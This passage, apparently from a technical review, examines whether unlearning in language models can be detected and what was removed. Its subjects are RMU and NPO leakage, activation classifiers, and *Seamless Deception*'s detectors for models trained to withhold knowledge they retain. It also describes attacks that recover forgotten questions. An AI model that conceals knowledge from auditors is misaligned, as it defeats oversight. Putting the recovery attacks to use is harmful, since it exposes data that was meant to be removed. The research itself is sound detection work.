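| CEU | 0.11 | 61% |
| RMU | 0.23 | 73% |
| WGA | 0.28 | 78% |
| GradDiff | 0.37 | 87% |

GradAscent is plain gradient ascent, and GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set. WGA (weighted gradient ascent) shrinks each step as a token becomes unlikely. CEU (cross-entropy unlearning) suppresses the correct tokens. Advantages ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across all eleven methods.

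The printed answers help explain this order. GradDiff's model answers three questions by writing "Literature" about 200 times, and WGA's model fills its answers with a repeated Chinese character and punctuation marks. Tiwary and colleagues stopped CEU and GradAscent early to keep the models usable, and some of the resulting answers are fluent and close to the original model's. In one case, the CEU model repeats the original's answer word for word. A low advantage can therefore mean that a method leaves few detectable signs of unlearning, or that it did little unlearning.

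An attacker who knew or guessed the unlearning method could do better than these figures by using only the measure that works for it. For GradDiff, the repetition measure alone reached an AUROC above 0.97, while the combined score's advantage of 0.37 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.87. The combined score takes the highest of several percentiles, so an ordinary answer can score high by chance on a measure that is useless for detecting the method used.

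### Why NPO leaks less than RMU here

Tiwary and colleagues also report a leakage score, on which higher is safer:

$$\mathrm{score} = \min\big(2(1 - \mathrm{AUROC}),\, 1\big)$$

On the eight-billion-parameter model, with 10% of the authors removed, NPO scores 0.866 (an AUROC of about 0.57) and RMU scores 0.476 (an AUROC of about 0.76). NPO was easier to detect than RMU in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but here it reveals less.

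The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. For example, two methods might each make 60% of a model's answers on the removed topic visibly odd, where the original model never gives odd answers. The broad method also makes 60% of all other answers odd, while the precise method leaves them alone. A detector that uses unrelated prompts to tell the unlearned model from the original can be right 80% of the time for the broad method, but can only guess for the precise one. Finding the forgotten questions within a single unlearned model is easier after the precise method, with an AUROC of 0.80, than after the broad one, where odd answers are equally common on every topic.

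NPO probably resembles the broadly damaging method and RMU the precise one. This is an inference, because neither group of researchers ran both comparisons on the same models, but Tiwary and colleagues' retain scores support it. They asked each model about authors it was supposed to remember, and the retain score is the average share of the correct answer's new content words that the model still produced. On the eight-billion-parameter model, with 10% of the authors removed, the score was 0.604 for NPO and 0.993 for RMU.

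The other methods follow the same pattern in that setting. Five of the eleven kept a retain score above 0.9 and had leakage scores from 0.426 to 0.710. The remaining six had retain scores of 0.604 or less and leakage scores from 0.866 to 1. With 5% of the authors removed, the two groups are almost as clearly separated, except for two methods that caused almost no forgetting and so had little to leak. The separation does not hold with 1% removed, when there are only 40 questions to forget.

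If this explanation is right, developers face a trade-off between damaging everything, which reveals that someone has altered the model, and damaging only the target, which reveals what the target was. However, TOFU's retained questions are also about invented authors, so they are much closer to the forgotten material than MMLU questions are to virology. The retain scores therefore show that NPO's damage spreads to related facts, but not that it reaches every topic.

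#### Where the explanation fits less well

Tiwary and colleagues repeated the test on two other benchmarks, MUSE and RWKU. MUSE has one collection of news articles and one of books, and RWKU covers facts about real public figures that the model learned in its original training. In the table, the forget score is the share of the correct answer's content words that no longer appear when the model answers questions about material it was meant to forget.

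| Test | NPO forget / retain / leakage | RMU forget / retain / leakage |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% removed, 8B | 0.908 / 0.316 / 0.998 | 0.602 / 0.985 / 1.000 |
| TOFU, 5% removed, 8B | 0.896 / 0.415 / 1.000 | 0.991 / 0.985 / 0.448 |
| TOFU, 10% removed, 8B | 0.872 / 0.604 / 0.866 | 0.969 / 0.993 / 0.476 |
| MUSE News, 7B | 0.908 / 0.604 / 0.679 | 0.892 / 0.394 / 0.846 |
| RWKU, 20 people removed, 8B | 0.921 / 0.682 / 0.659 | 0.860 / 0.722 / 1.000 |

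The order is reversed on MUSE News, where NPO leaks more than RMU. This fits the explanation, because RMU did more general damage than NPO there. The first row also fits, because RMU removed only about 60% of the content and the attacker had nothing to notice in its remaining answers.

On RWKU, RMU forgot most of what it was meant to forget and kept slightly more of the rest than NPO did, so its forgotten answers should have stood out, but its leakage score was a perfect 1. The abnormality score detects refusals and repetition, so it can miss answers that are fluent but false. RMU's wrong answers on RWKU may have been of that kind. The same weakness could explain part of NPO's good result on TOFU, since several of its printed answers are fluent inventions that someone who already knew the facts would spot at once.

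An attacker can also still learn something when the leakage score is perfect, because the formula gives a score of 1 to every AUROC of 0.5 or lower, even when the attacker could do better than chance by reversing the rule. Every method's advantage was at least 0.10, so NPO's forgotten answers must also have differed somewhat from the others.

Small differences in these figures are weak evidence. The reported advantages and leakage scores are slightly inconsistent. For the three-billion-parameter model with 10% of the authors removed, the researchers' default setting, RMU's leakage score of 0.404 implies an advantage of 0.30, but the reported advantage is 0.23. The training settings also varied. On TOFU, the researchers trained NPO with a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) five times RMU's. On MUSE, they raised RMU's rate a hundredfold, which may be why RMU did so much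 more damage. Different settings could change which method looks safer. Tiwary and colleagues also propose a way of sampling answers that narrows the range of advantages to 0.11–0.15.

### From "unlearned" to "which data"

Once an investigator knows that a model has undergone unlearning, they can try to find out what the developer removed. Chen and colleagues report that an investigator can use simple statistics of the model's output to identify whether a piece of data belongs to the forget set, with over 70% accuracy. One statistic is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Both require token probabilities, not just the generated text, and the divergence also requires a second distribution, presumably the original model's.

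Deepak and colleagues report up to 99% accuracy in a study of 258 unlearned models, but on a different task and with much more access. In *FUMA*, another version of the same paper, Mou, Deepak and colleagues describe making LLaMA-2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer, usually with gradient difference (GradDiff). The attacker then receives five questions, knows that exactly one was forgotten, and has to pick it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

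| What the attacker uses | Access needed | Forgotten question found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | text | 22.5% |
| Loss on each question | token probabilities | 19.8% |
| Change in loss since unlearning | token probabilities from both models | 49.3% |
| Size of the gradient | weights | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the added layers relative to the rest | weights, with the added layers still separate | 99.0% |

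The last attack exploits the researchers' use of LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for unlearning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them. For each candidate question, the attacker computes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the extra matrices and divides this by its sensitivity to changes in the frozen weights. The ratio is unusually high for the forgotten question because the extra matrices were trained on it for 600 passes.

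This attack loses little accuracy as the list grows, and still finds the forgotten question 98% of the time among 1,000 candidates. When Mou and colleagues gave the attacker the 2,878 questions in a benchmark instead of a shortlist, it first narrowed down the topic and then found the right question for 27 of the 30 models. But a developer can merge the extra matrices into the main weights before releasing a model. An attacker without the original weights could not then separate the two, and would have to use something closer to the 40.5% attack. The researchers did not test models unlearned by changing all the weights.

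The text result, 22.5%, is within sampling error of guessing. This suggests a model can forget one fact without any sign in its answers, but that isn't true of every method. Au and colleagues recovered up to 95% of the forgotten prompts from text alone, without the original model, after unlearning with DPO, NPO or LUNAR, a method that redirects activations towards those of a refusal. Their attacker needs some questions that the developer did not remove. It takes names and question templates from them, combines these into new questions, and watches for refusals. After each answer, it updates its estimates of which names and templates are suspicious and focuses on those, which can reduce the number of queries by up to 99.7% compared with an exhaustive search.

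Accuracy differs because models respond differently to questions about what they have unlearned. Mou and colleagues checked that their models gave plausible answers to the forgotten question, so GPT-4 had no visible sign of unlearning to detect. Au and colleagues studied models that refuse, and a refusal on one name but not on neighbouring names reveals what was unlearned. NPO's formula doesn't require refusals, and in the examples that Tiwary and colleagues print, NPO models give invented answers, so the same attack might fail on their models.

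*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that uses access to both the original and unlearned models to reconstruct removed text without prior knowledge of its contents. The attack searches for plausible word sequences on which the two models' outputs differ.

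## Why answers on unrelated topics carry a trace

RMU and NPO each target one topic, but every prompt passes through the same weights, so a change that alters answers about viruses can also alter answers about clustering algorithms. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much different texts depend on the same weights. For each collection of text, they ranked the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B by how strongly the model's prediction loss on that text responds to them. Books that they later made the model unlearn shared about 54% of their top 10,000 weights with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Two random lists of 10,000 drawn from the model's eight billion weights would probably have none in common.

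A single training step shows how the change spreads. Take one weight matrix $W$, which turns an input vector $a$ into $Wa$. With plain gradient descent, a step on a forget-set token with input $a$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For a token in some other prompt, with input $b$, the output then changes by

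$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta\, (a \cdot b)\, g$$

This is zero only if $b$ is perpendicular to $a$. Two English texts share grammar, punctuation and common words, so their internal vectors usually overlap. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* proposes finding the directions that many texts share and removing them before computing each update. According to *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), RMU can also damage unrelated knowledge because its target vector is random, so part of each update has nothing to do with the topic.

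The retain loss limits this spread but doesn't stop it. If training settles at a minimum of the weighted sum of the two losses, their gradients must cancel:

$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta_u) = -\lambda\, \nabla \ell_r(\theta_u)$$

RMU's retain loss and its gradient are both zero when the activations on the retain set haven't moved. So if the forget loss still has any gradient at the end of training, the activations must have moved even on the retain set. A larger $\lambda$ makes that movement smaller. The retain loss also acts only on the retain set's tokens, according to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

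*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for the worst results of this spread. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though nothing in the forget set would help to answer it. The search covers topics close to the removed one, then uses reinforcement learning to generate questions likely to get poor answers, on a wide range of topics. A detector can work even when the answers are as good as before, provided they differ in a consistent way.

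### Looking for a shift inside the model

Chen and colleagues recorded the activations of original and unlearned models on 3,000 MMLU questions to find where the systematic difference lies. They borrowed their method from research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. In a backdoored model, poisoned examples can stand out along one direction in activation space.

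The method first stacks the activation vectors into a matrix $A$, with one row per answer and one column per vector entry. It then centres the matrix by subtracting each column's average. Without this step, the main direction in the data would mostly point from zero to the average activation, which does not describe how the answers differ.

The singular value decomposition then writes the centred matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

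$$A = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how widely the answers spread along them. Principal component analysis finds the same directions. The first, $v_1$, is the unit vector that maximizes $\|Av\|^2$. Projecting an answer's activation $h$ onto $v_1$ means computing $h \cdot v_1$, which reduces thousands of numbers to one. Plotting these numbers separately for the two models shows whether the distributions differ.

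The decomposition doesn't use labels for which model produced each row, so any separation between the two distributions can't come from fitting the labels. If they do separate, the difference between the models must be among the largest patterns in the data.

Chen and colleagues found such a shift in the final layer of Yi-34B after NPO. After RMU, they found no shift in the final layer, but they did find one in the output of layer 13's down-projection. A layer's feed-forward network expands a vector, transforms it, and then uses the down-projection matrix to compress it to its original width. They found the same pattern in layers 14 and 15 of Yi-34B and in layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. RMU had edited weights in all four layers.

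The location of each method's trace is consistent with its loss. NPO's loss depends on output probabilities, so training has to change the last vector before the output. RMU's loss depends on activations at a chosen middle layer, not on the layers above it.

One account of RMU may also explain why its shift on unrelated questions is small but regular. Arditi and Chughtai found in 2024 that they could restore much of a model's lost knowledge by removing a single direction from its activations. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports their suggestion that an RMU model works partly by detecting a hazardous prompt and then adding a large vector that overwrites its ordinary activations. If the detection is always slightly active, the model would add a little of the same vector on a history question too. Researchers could check this by measuring the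 angle between $v_1$ in the edited layer and RMU's random target vector. A small angle would support the explanation.

### From the edited layers to the output

A transformer's layers don't replace the vector they receive. Each layer $l$ computes an addition $f_l$ and adds it to a running total, the residual stream:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Suppose that unlearning shifts the stream by a small vector $\delta$ at layer $l$. After the next layer, the shift is approximately

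$$\big(I + J_l(h_l)\big)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f_l$. The identity term carries the original shift upwards unchanged, and the other term is the layer's reaction to it. Dang and colleagues analyse RMU on forget-set text in a similar way, treating the change at the edited layer as noise and asking how far it moves the output of later layers.

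Because the derivatives $J_l(h_l)$ depend on the prompt, a shift that is the same for every question at layer 7 becomes many different shifts by the final layer. Later layers also add a lot of variation because they prepare different words for different questions. Both effects would keep the first singular vector from capturing the shift, even if no information were lost.

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the traces "propagate nonlinearly to the final layer", where they form low-dimensional manifolds, meaning curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. The evidence for these surfaces is a UMAP plot of Zephyr-7B's final layer, in which the activations of the original and RMU models form separate groups. UMAP draws high-dimensional points on a flat page, keeping near neighbours together as far as possible.

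That picture is weak evidence because it was made with supervised UMAP, which uses the labels as well as the points and weakens the links between points with different labels before drawing them. It can separate two groups even when the labels are random. A fairer test would fit the map on the answers to some of the questions, then place the remaining answers on it without their labels. Rerunning the method with shuffled labels would also show how much of the gap the method itself creates.

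The activation classifier's accuracy on new questions is better evidence that the final layer still contains a signal. After RMU, that accuracy is generally above 90% on unrelated prompts. Chen and colleagues' best RMU results for each of the four models range from 99.45% to 99.93%. These results almost certainly come from activations, since the text classifiers' reported accuracies after RMU stay below 96%. However, the best results may include questions about the removed topic.

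High accuracy and the missing shift along $v_1$ don't show that the boundary between the models is curved, though, because both can occur when the boundary is flat. Suppose the answers' activations vary most with the subject of the question, with a variance of 9 in that direction. Suppose also that the two models' averages differ by 2 units in a perpendicular direction, where each model's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The gap between the averages adds a variance of 1 in the perpendicular direction, for a total of 1.01. The first singular vector will therefore follow the subject, and the two models' projections onto it will look identical. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the averages is ten standard deviations from each and would classify nearly every answer correctly.

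The trace after RMU might be a linear shift in a direction along which the activations usually vary little. It would help to train a linear classifier on the final-layer activations and compare it with the two-layer network on new questions. If the linear classifier did much worse, that would support the claim about curved surfaces.

### Why the words carry less of it

Much of the signal is lost when the model draws a token, because one draw reveals very little about a small change in probabilities.

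To see how little, let $p$ be the original model's distribution over the next token, and let $d_i$ be the amount by which unlearning changes the score of token $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence an average token provides about which model wrote it. For small changes, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(d)$$

The variance weights each token by its probability. If unlearning changes only the scores of words the model would almost never write, the text hardly changes. If it raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

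Suppose the score changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, which alters a typical word's odds by about 10%. The divergence is then 0.005 per token. Divergences add up over an answer, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Combined with the earlier ceiling on accuracy, this bound gives the following limits for a model that samples from its full distribution.

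| Standard deviation of score changes | Answer length | Total divergence | Best possible accuracy from text, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 token | 0.005 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 200 tokens | 1.0 | 85% |
| 0.05 | 200 tokens | 0.25 | 68% |

These numbers are illustrative because the size of the score changes in the four models isn't public. Even a text detector that makes perfect use of every word can do poorly, as in this example. Activations don't have this limit because the model computes them without random sampling.

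*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a related argument about whether removed knowledge remains in the model, rather than whether someone has altered the model. It derives an upper limit on how much a model's output reveals about a sensitive concept, and a lower limit on how much the hidden representations still contain. Changing the part of the model that produces the output can push the upper limit close to zero without affecting the lower one. Here too, the last step discards information that the earlier layers contain.

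### Footprints outside the removed topic

Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, looks for changes outside the removed topic without any classifier. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, and measured how the role of each weight had changed. The weight's sensitivity on a collection of text $C$ is its average squared gradient:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

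Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary next-token loss. They put the sensitivities of all the measured weights into one long vector, and report how far that vector moved, relative to its original length:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CoFi}(C) = \frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta) - \hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after unlearning. They computed this on three kinds of text: the removed topic, adjacent text that the model should still handle (for WMDP, general bioscience and programming), and WikiText. A method called ATU barely changed any of the models, so its figures show how large a shift the measurement produces when almost nothing has happened.

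The table gives the shifts after unlearning WMDP, in the order removed topic / adjacent text / WikiText.

| Model | RMU | NPO | ATU, WikiText only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9% / 4.1% / 0.07% | 6.6% / 11.7% / 3.4% | 0.06% |
| Zephyr-7B | 22.1% / 22.6% / 2.5% | 25.4% / 35.0% / 16.9% | 0.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.24% | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9% | 0.21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06% / 0.03% / 0.24% | 10.0% / 12.6% / 0.24% | 0.24% |

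Ataee and Triantafillou sort the results into four classes. A run is a no-op if no shift reaches 1.5%, and globally destructive if WikiText shifts at least three quarters as much as the removed topic or the adjacent text, whichever shifts more. The remaining runs are partially localized if the removed topic shifts more than the adjacent text, and collateral dominant otherwise. NPO is collateral dominant on all four models. RMU is partially localized on the two Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr and a no-op on Qwen. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent and gradient difference are globally destructive, with WikiText shifts of 15.3% and 11.4%.

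On WMDP, nearly every method with a measurable effect on the removed topic also changed the adjacent text. Ataee and Triantafillou say this happens because the model learned hazardous and ordinary biology from the same broad training data and uses the same parameter pathways for both. RMU also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions by 28% of its original value.

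This could affect the detection results because some MMLU questions are close to the removed topic, but those questions come from three of MMLU's 57 subjects. A classifier that was always right on these subjects and guessed on the rest would score about 53%, far below the 78.87% that the text classifier reached on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Medical and other computing subjects could also contribute, and a breakdown of accuracy by subject would show how much.

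The WikiText figures agree well with the detection results for NPO on Zephyr. The 16.9% shift is the only NPO shift in the table that exceeds ATU's by more than the margin of error. The model's perplexity on WikiText also rose by a factor of about 90, so it is unsurprising that a classifier recognises its answers on any subject.

The size of RMU's WikiText shift doesn't match how detectable RMU is on unrelated prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the shift is no larger than ATU's, within the margin of error, yet the activation classifier generally detects RMU on these prompts. The shift was about ten times as large on Zephyr as on Llama-3.1-8B, but the text classifier was near chance on Zephyr's MMLU answers and well above chance on Llama's.

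Part of the mismatch may come from differences in training. Ataee and Triantafillou trained small LoRA matrices in every layer, so their RMU models differ from Chen and colleagues'. The measure may also be too coarse. It squares the gradients, so a few very sensitive weights can dominate it, whereas a classifier can combine thousands of tiny shifts in the same direction. A footprint near zero therefore doesn't rule out a trace that a classifier could learn.

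A large footprint may have little effect on answers. DPO's footprint on adjacent text was 17.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but accuracy on the related MMLU subjects fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the 12 methods, how much larger the footprint was on the removed topic than on adjacent text barely correlated with how much more accuracy fell on the removed topic than on adjacent subjects ($r = -0.13$). The accuracy tests used only 40 questions per subject, so they could have missed small effects.

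How far the change spreads also depends on what the developer removes. When Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of books and then used NPO to remove some of them, the shift was 13.3% on the removed books and 0.03% on the others. They advise caution about this contrast because the two sets of books share relatively few of the weights that matter most to each. On TOFU's invented authors, at least 15 of the 20 runs per model, which included noise-added variants of eight methods, were no-ops. Removing facts that a model learned during brief fine-tuning may take only a small change.

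Chen and colleagues tested only the removal of WMDP's hazardous knowledge, which models learn from their broad original training. Detection from unrelated prompts may therefore be less accurate when a model has unlearned only one person's records.

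## Whether the classifier detects unlearning or any change to a model

A classifier that separates an original model from its unlearned version may not have learned to recognize unlearning specifically. Unlearning suppresses some knowledge, but it also involves extra training and may make the model's writing worse. If the classifier is trained only on outputs from these two versions, it can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

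The distinction between detecting unlearning and detecting any change matters when a model's history is unknown, because the model may have been fine-tuned, compressed or changed in some other routine way. If those changes also set off the detector, an attacker would waste effort on models with no suppressed knowledge, and a developer could fine-tune a model on any data and satisfy an auditor who took an alarm as evidence of unlearning. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who knows that a company runs one original and one unlearned model and only wants to know which is answering.

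### Where a third model would fall

A simple geometric case shows what is at stake. Suppose a detector represents each answer as a point in space. Put the original's average answer at zero, and let $u$ be the shift from there to the unlearned model's average answer. If answers scatter equally in all directions, the best boundary lies halfway along $u$ and at right angles to it. Now take a copy of the original that a developer has fine-tuned for some harmless purpose, which shifted its average answer by $w$. That average lies on the "unlearned" side of the boundary if

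$$\|w\| \cos\varphi > \tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two shifts. If the shifts are equally long, the detector will flag most of the fine-tuned copy's answers whenever the angle is below 60°. If fine-tuning moved the answers twice as far as unlearning did, any angle below about 75° is enough.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a random change to a model would rarely cause a false alarm. But training doesn't change models at random. Many kinds of training might shorten answers or lower the probabilities a model assigns to its words, and any such shared effect reduces the angle between the changes they cause. The detector can't learn to correct for this unless its training data includes fine-tuned copies.

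### The missing control groups

A researcher could find out what a detector responds to by testing it on models that share only some features with an unlearned one.

| Control group | What it shares with an unlearned model | What frequent alarms would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original after ordinary fine-tuning of equal strength | extra training | The detector responds to retraining in general |
| Quantised copy, with weights stored at lower precision | slightly altered weights | It responds to any disturbance |
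| Copy with random noise added to its weights until it writes equally badly | lost fluency | It responds to damage |
| Retrained reference | missing knowledge | It responds to ignorance of the topic |

"Equal strength" should mean that answers to unrelated prompts shift by the same amount, because the size of that shift affects the result, as the inequality above shows. Training for the same number of steps wouldn't guarantee equal shifts. For RMU, a good control would train the same layers on the same biology papers, but with the ordinary next-token prediction loss.

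Neither of the two main detection studies seems to have included such groups. Chen and colleagues trained their classifiers only on original and unlearned models, and *Seamless Deception* used only untouched models for comparison.

Other researchers have compared unlearned models with retrained ones, but to answer different questions. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* reports that an adversary can tell the two apart, so missing knowledge can't be the only difference between an unlearned model and its original. But that doesn't show how a classifier trained on original and unlearned models would label a retrained one. A retrained model would also be very hard to build as a control for hazardous knowledge.

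Without any new kind of model, a researcher could train a detector on RMU models and test it on NPO models, then do the reverse. If neither detector recognised the other method's models, there would be little reason to think that unlearning leaves a general trace rather than a separate one for each method. If both did, they could be detecting either a common signature of unlearning or a common side effect of training, and the researcher would still need the control groups to tell which.

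### Transfer from one model to another

Chen and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one model works on another. For each of their four models, they trained a classifier on pre-logit activations from the original and its RMU version, then applied it to all four. Wizwand's *rmu unlearning detection* lists the highest accuracy on each test model, which ranges from 99.45% to 99.93% and presumably comes from the detector trained on that same model. Wizwand gives the full results for two of the test models in *RMU Unlearning Detection on Llama-3.1-8B (test)* and *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)*.

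| Tested on | Detector trained on the same model | Detectors trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 99.58% | 82.45%, 75.31%, 75.03% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.45% | 98.45%, 95.35%, 48.95% |

The three lower results on LLaMA come from the detectors trained on Zephyr, Qwen and Yi. On Qwen, the 48.95% almost certainly belongs to the detector trained on LLaMA, because that is the one Chen and colleagues found to transfer poorly. The 98.45% and 95.35% would then belong to the detectors trained on Zephyr and Yi, in some order.

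A detector trained on Zephyr could succeed on Zephyr by learning what the original model's activations look like and flagging everything else. That wouldn't help it on Qwen, because it wasn't trained on the original Qwen model. Two of the detectors did transfer, so they must have learned something that distinguishes RMU models from originals in more than one family.

It is a little surprising that anything carries over between models. Qwen2.5-14B's pre-logit vector has 5,120 entries and LLaMA-3.1-8B's has 4,096, so a classifier for one can't take the other's vectors as input without conversion. Even if two models have vectors of the same length, there is no reason to expect a given entry to mean the same thing in both when they were trained separately. Identifying the feature that carries over would help show whether it is specific to unlearning.

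But transfer does not rule out the other explanations. All the altered models had undergone RMU to remove the same hazardous knowledge, and the test included no models altered in any other way. The results could look the same if RMU slightly damages every model in a similar way, or if any further training changes a model's outputs similarly.

In their slides, Chen and colleagues call the results "strong generalization". That fits two of the three transfers to Qwen, but the results on LLaMA are much weaker. A detector would score about 75% if it were always right on the removed topic and guessed on everything else, provided that half of the test answers concerned each. It would also score about 75% if it flagged every answer from the unlearned model and wrongly flagged half of the original model's. In the second case, the detector would be useless for showing that a model of unknown history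 had undergone unlearning, so the rates of missed detections and false alarms need to be reported separately.

The 48.95% is also ambiguous. It is compatible with guessing unless the test contained more than about 8,700 answers, but a detector can score close to 50% either because it can't separate the two models' answers or because it gives them all the same label. Qwen's activations might all fall on one side of a boundary drawn for LLaMA, even if those of the original and unlearned versions are well separated. An AUC would distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. If the AUC were high, the investigator could fix the detector by moving the boundary, but would need some answers from a model known to be an original.

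### Detectors trained on short stories

Dhananjay Ashok, Ruth-Ann Armstrong and Jonathan May gave their detectors a harder transfer test in *Seamless Deception*. They studied models that withhold what they still know about a topic. This has a different aim from unlearning, but developers can use similar training methods for both. The topics were athletes, politicians, cities, wars and philosophy. The researchers avoided dangerous subjects because safety training may already have changed how models answer questions about them.

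The prompts come from WritingPrompts, a dataset of requests for short stories, and are unrelated to the withheld topics. The detector is a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an output layer that chooses between two labels. Its input is the text of the story rather than a vector from a separate encoder, and training adjusts all of its weights. An auditor would classify many stories from a suspect model and use the majority label.

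The suspect models were versions of Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-12B. In the realistic test, the detector's training data excluded both the suspect's base model and the topic it withheld. For example, a detector tested on a Llama model that withheld knowledge of athletes was trained on data from Mistral and Gemma models that withheld the other four topics. Half of the test stories came from the suspect model and half from its unmodified original.

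In this test, accuracy stayed above 95% for models trained to withhold, with each of three training methods. Models that were only instructed to withhold were much harder to detect. The detector mostly failed on them in the realistic test, but did better when its training data included stories from the suspect model.

This is broader evidence of transfer than Chen and colleagues', because the topic changes along with the model. It shows that the detector doesn't depend on the particular knowledge a developer targeted, but not that it recognises an attempt to suppress knowledge. The trained models' training mixture also included Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers meant to preserve their general abilities. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and plain, and a model trained on them may write shorter and plainer stories. Fine-tuning the original models on Alpaca alone would provide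 the control needed to test this.

#### Is it only damage?

Ashok and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to how destructive the training was. Stories from the trained models averaged a perplexity of 5.57, compared with 4.01 for the models that had only received an instruction. They also contained fewer distinct three-token sequences, an average of 228 compared with 314, which the researchers take as a sign of repetition. Part of that difference may be due to length, since a shorter story would also contain fewer distinct sequences.

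Stories varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 5.48 and 3.95 for perplexity, and 121 and 195 for the number of distinct sequences. If both measures followed roughly bell-shaped curves, the best cutoff would sort the two groups' stories with about 59% accuracy using perplexity and about 64% using distinct sequences, both far below 95%. The detector therefore probably uses more than these two symptoms, but that could still include other kinds of damage. The comparison is also between two kinds of withholding model, so it doesn't measure how much worse the trained models wrote than their originals.

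The human results support the same conclusion. Ten computer science graduate students studied labelled examples, then judged ten stories for each of the two methods. They were right 70% of the time for a trained model and 64% for an instructed one, a difference well within sampling error for 100 judgments each. Their agreement with each other was low, at 21.5 for the trained model and 3.4 for the instructed one, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. So people could notice some signs, but the stories weren't broken badly enough to make the answer obvious.

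The researchers argue that damage isn't the whole explanation, because classifiers can sometimes detect the instructed models too, and the instruction doesn't make their writing worse. But the comparison model received no such instruction. Almost any added instruction might change how a model tells a story, so this test also needs a control in which the same model gets an irrelevant instruction of similar length.

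They also tried an older method, which asks a model a fixed list of yes-or-no questions and applies a simple classifier to the answers. It wrongly flagged an untouched Llama3-70B as concealing knowledge. A detector can therefore raise a false alarm just because a model differs from those in the detector's training data.

Damage to the model is a convincing explanation of Chen and colleagues' results for NPO, but less so for RMU on Yi-34B, because that model's answers to unrelated prompts stayed fluent. Even if damage doesn't explain the RMU result, the classifier may be responding to retraining in general, which is a serious possibility given the evidence on ordinary fine-tuning.

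### Other changes also leave traces

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked whether customers can tell that a company is serving an altered version of a model. Their test requires no training and no examples of altered models. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from the reference model and from the service, and measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. With $k$ for that count, the difference between the models is

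$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(y,z)]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference model, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the service. If the models are the same, an answer from one matches an answer from the other as often as two answers from the same model match, and the three terms cancel. To judge whether a result above zero could be chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

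Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on programming code, with a small learning rate, and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original model. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, using 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens from each model, even though the code was unrelated to the passages. They conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text, and mention that this may matter for unlearning.

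So ordinary training, like unlearning, leaves a trace on unrelated prompts, and so do changes that involve no training. With the same number of answers, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantised models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its own text. It did much worse on copies stored in a 16-bit format, which behave almost exactly like the full-precision model.

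Later methods are more sensitive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send a service the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities it returns for possible first tokens of the reply. They average these for each token and compare the averages from two dates. This can detect a single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, even though the prompt is unrelated to the training data. Across 290 altered versions of five models, the method's AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Many of the alterations were tiny, and fine-tuning with LoRA was hard to detect with every method.

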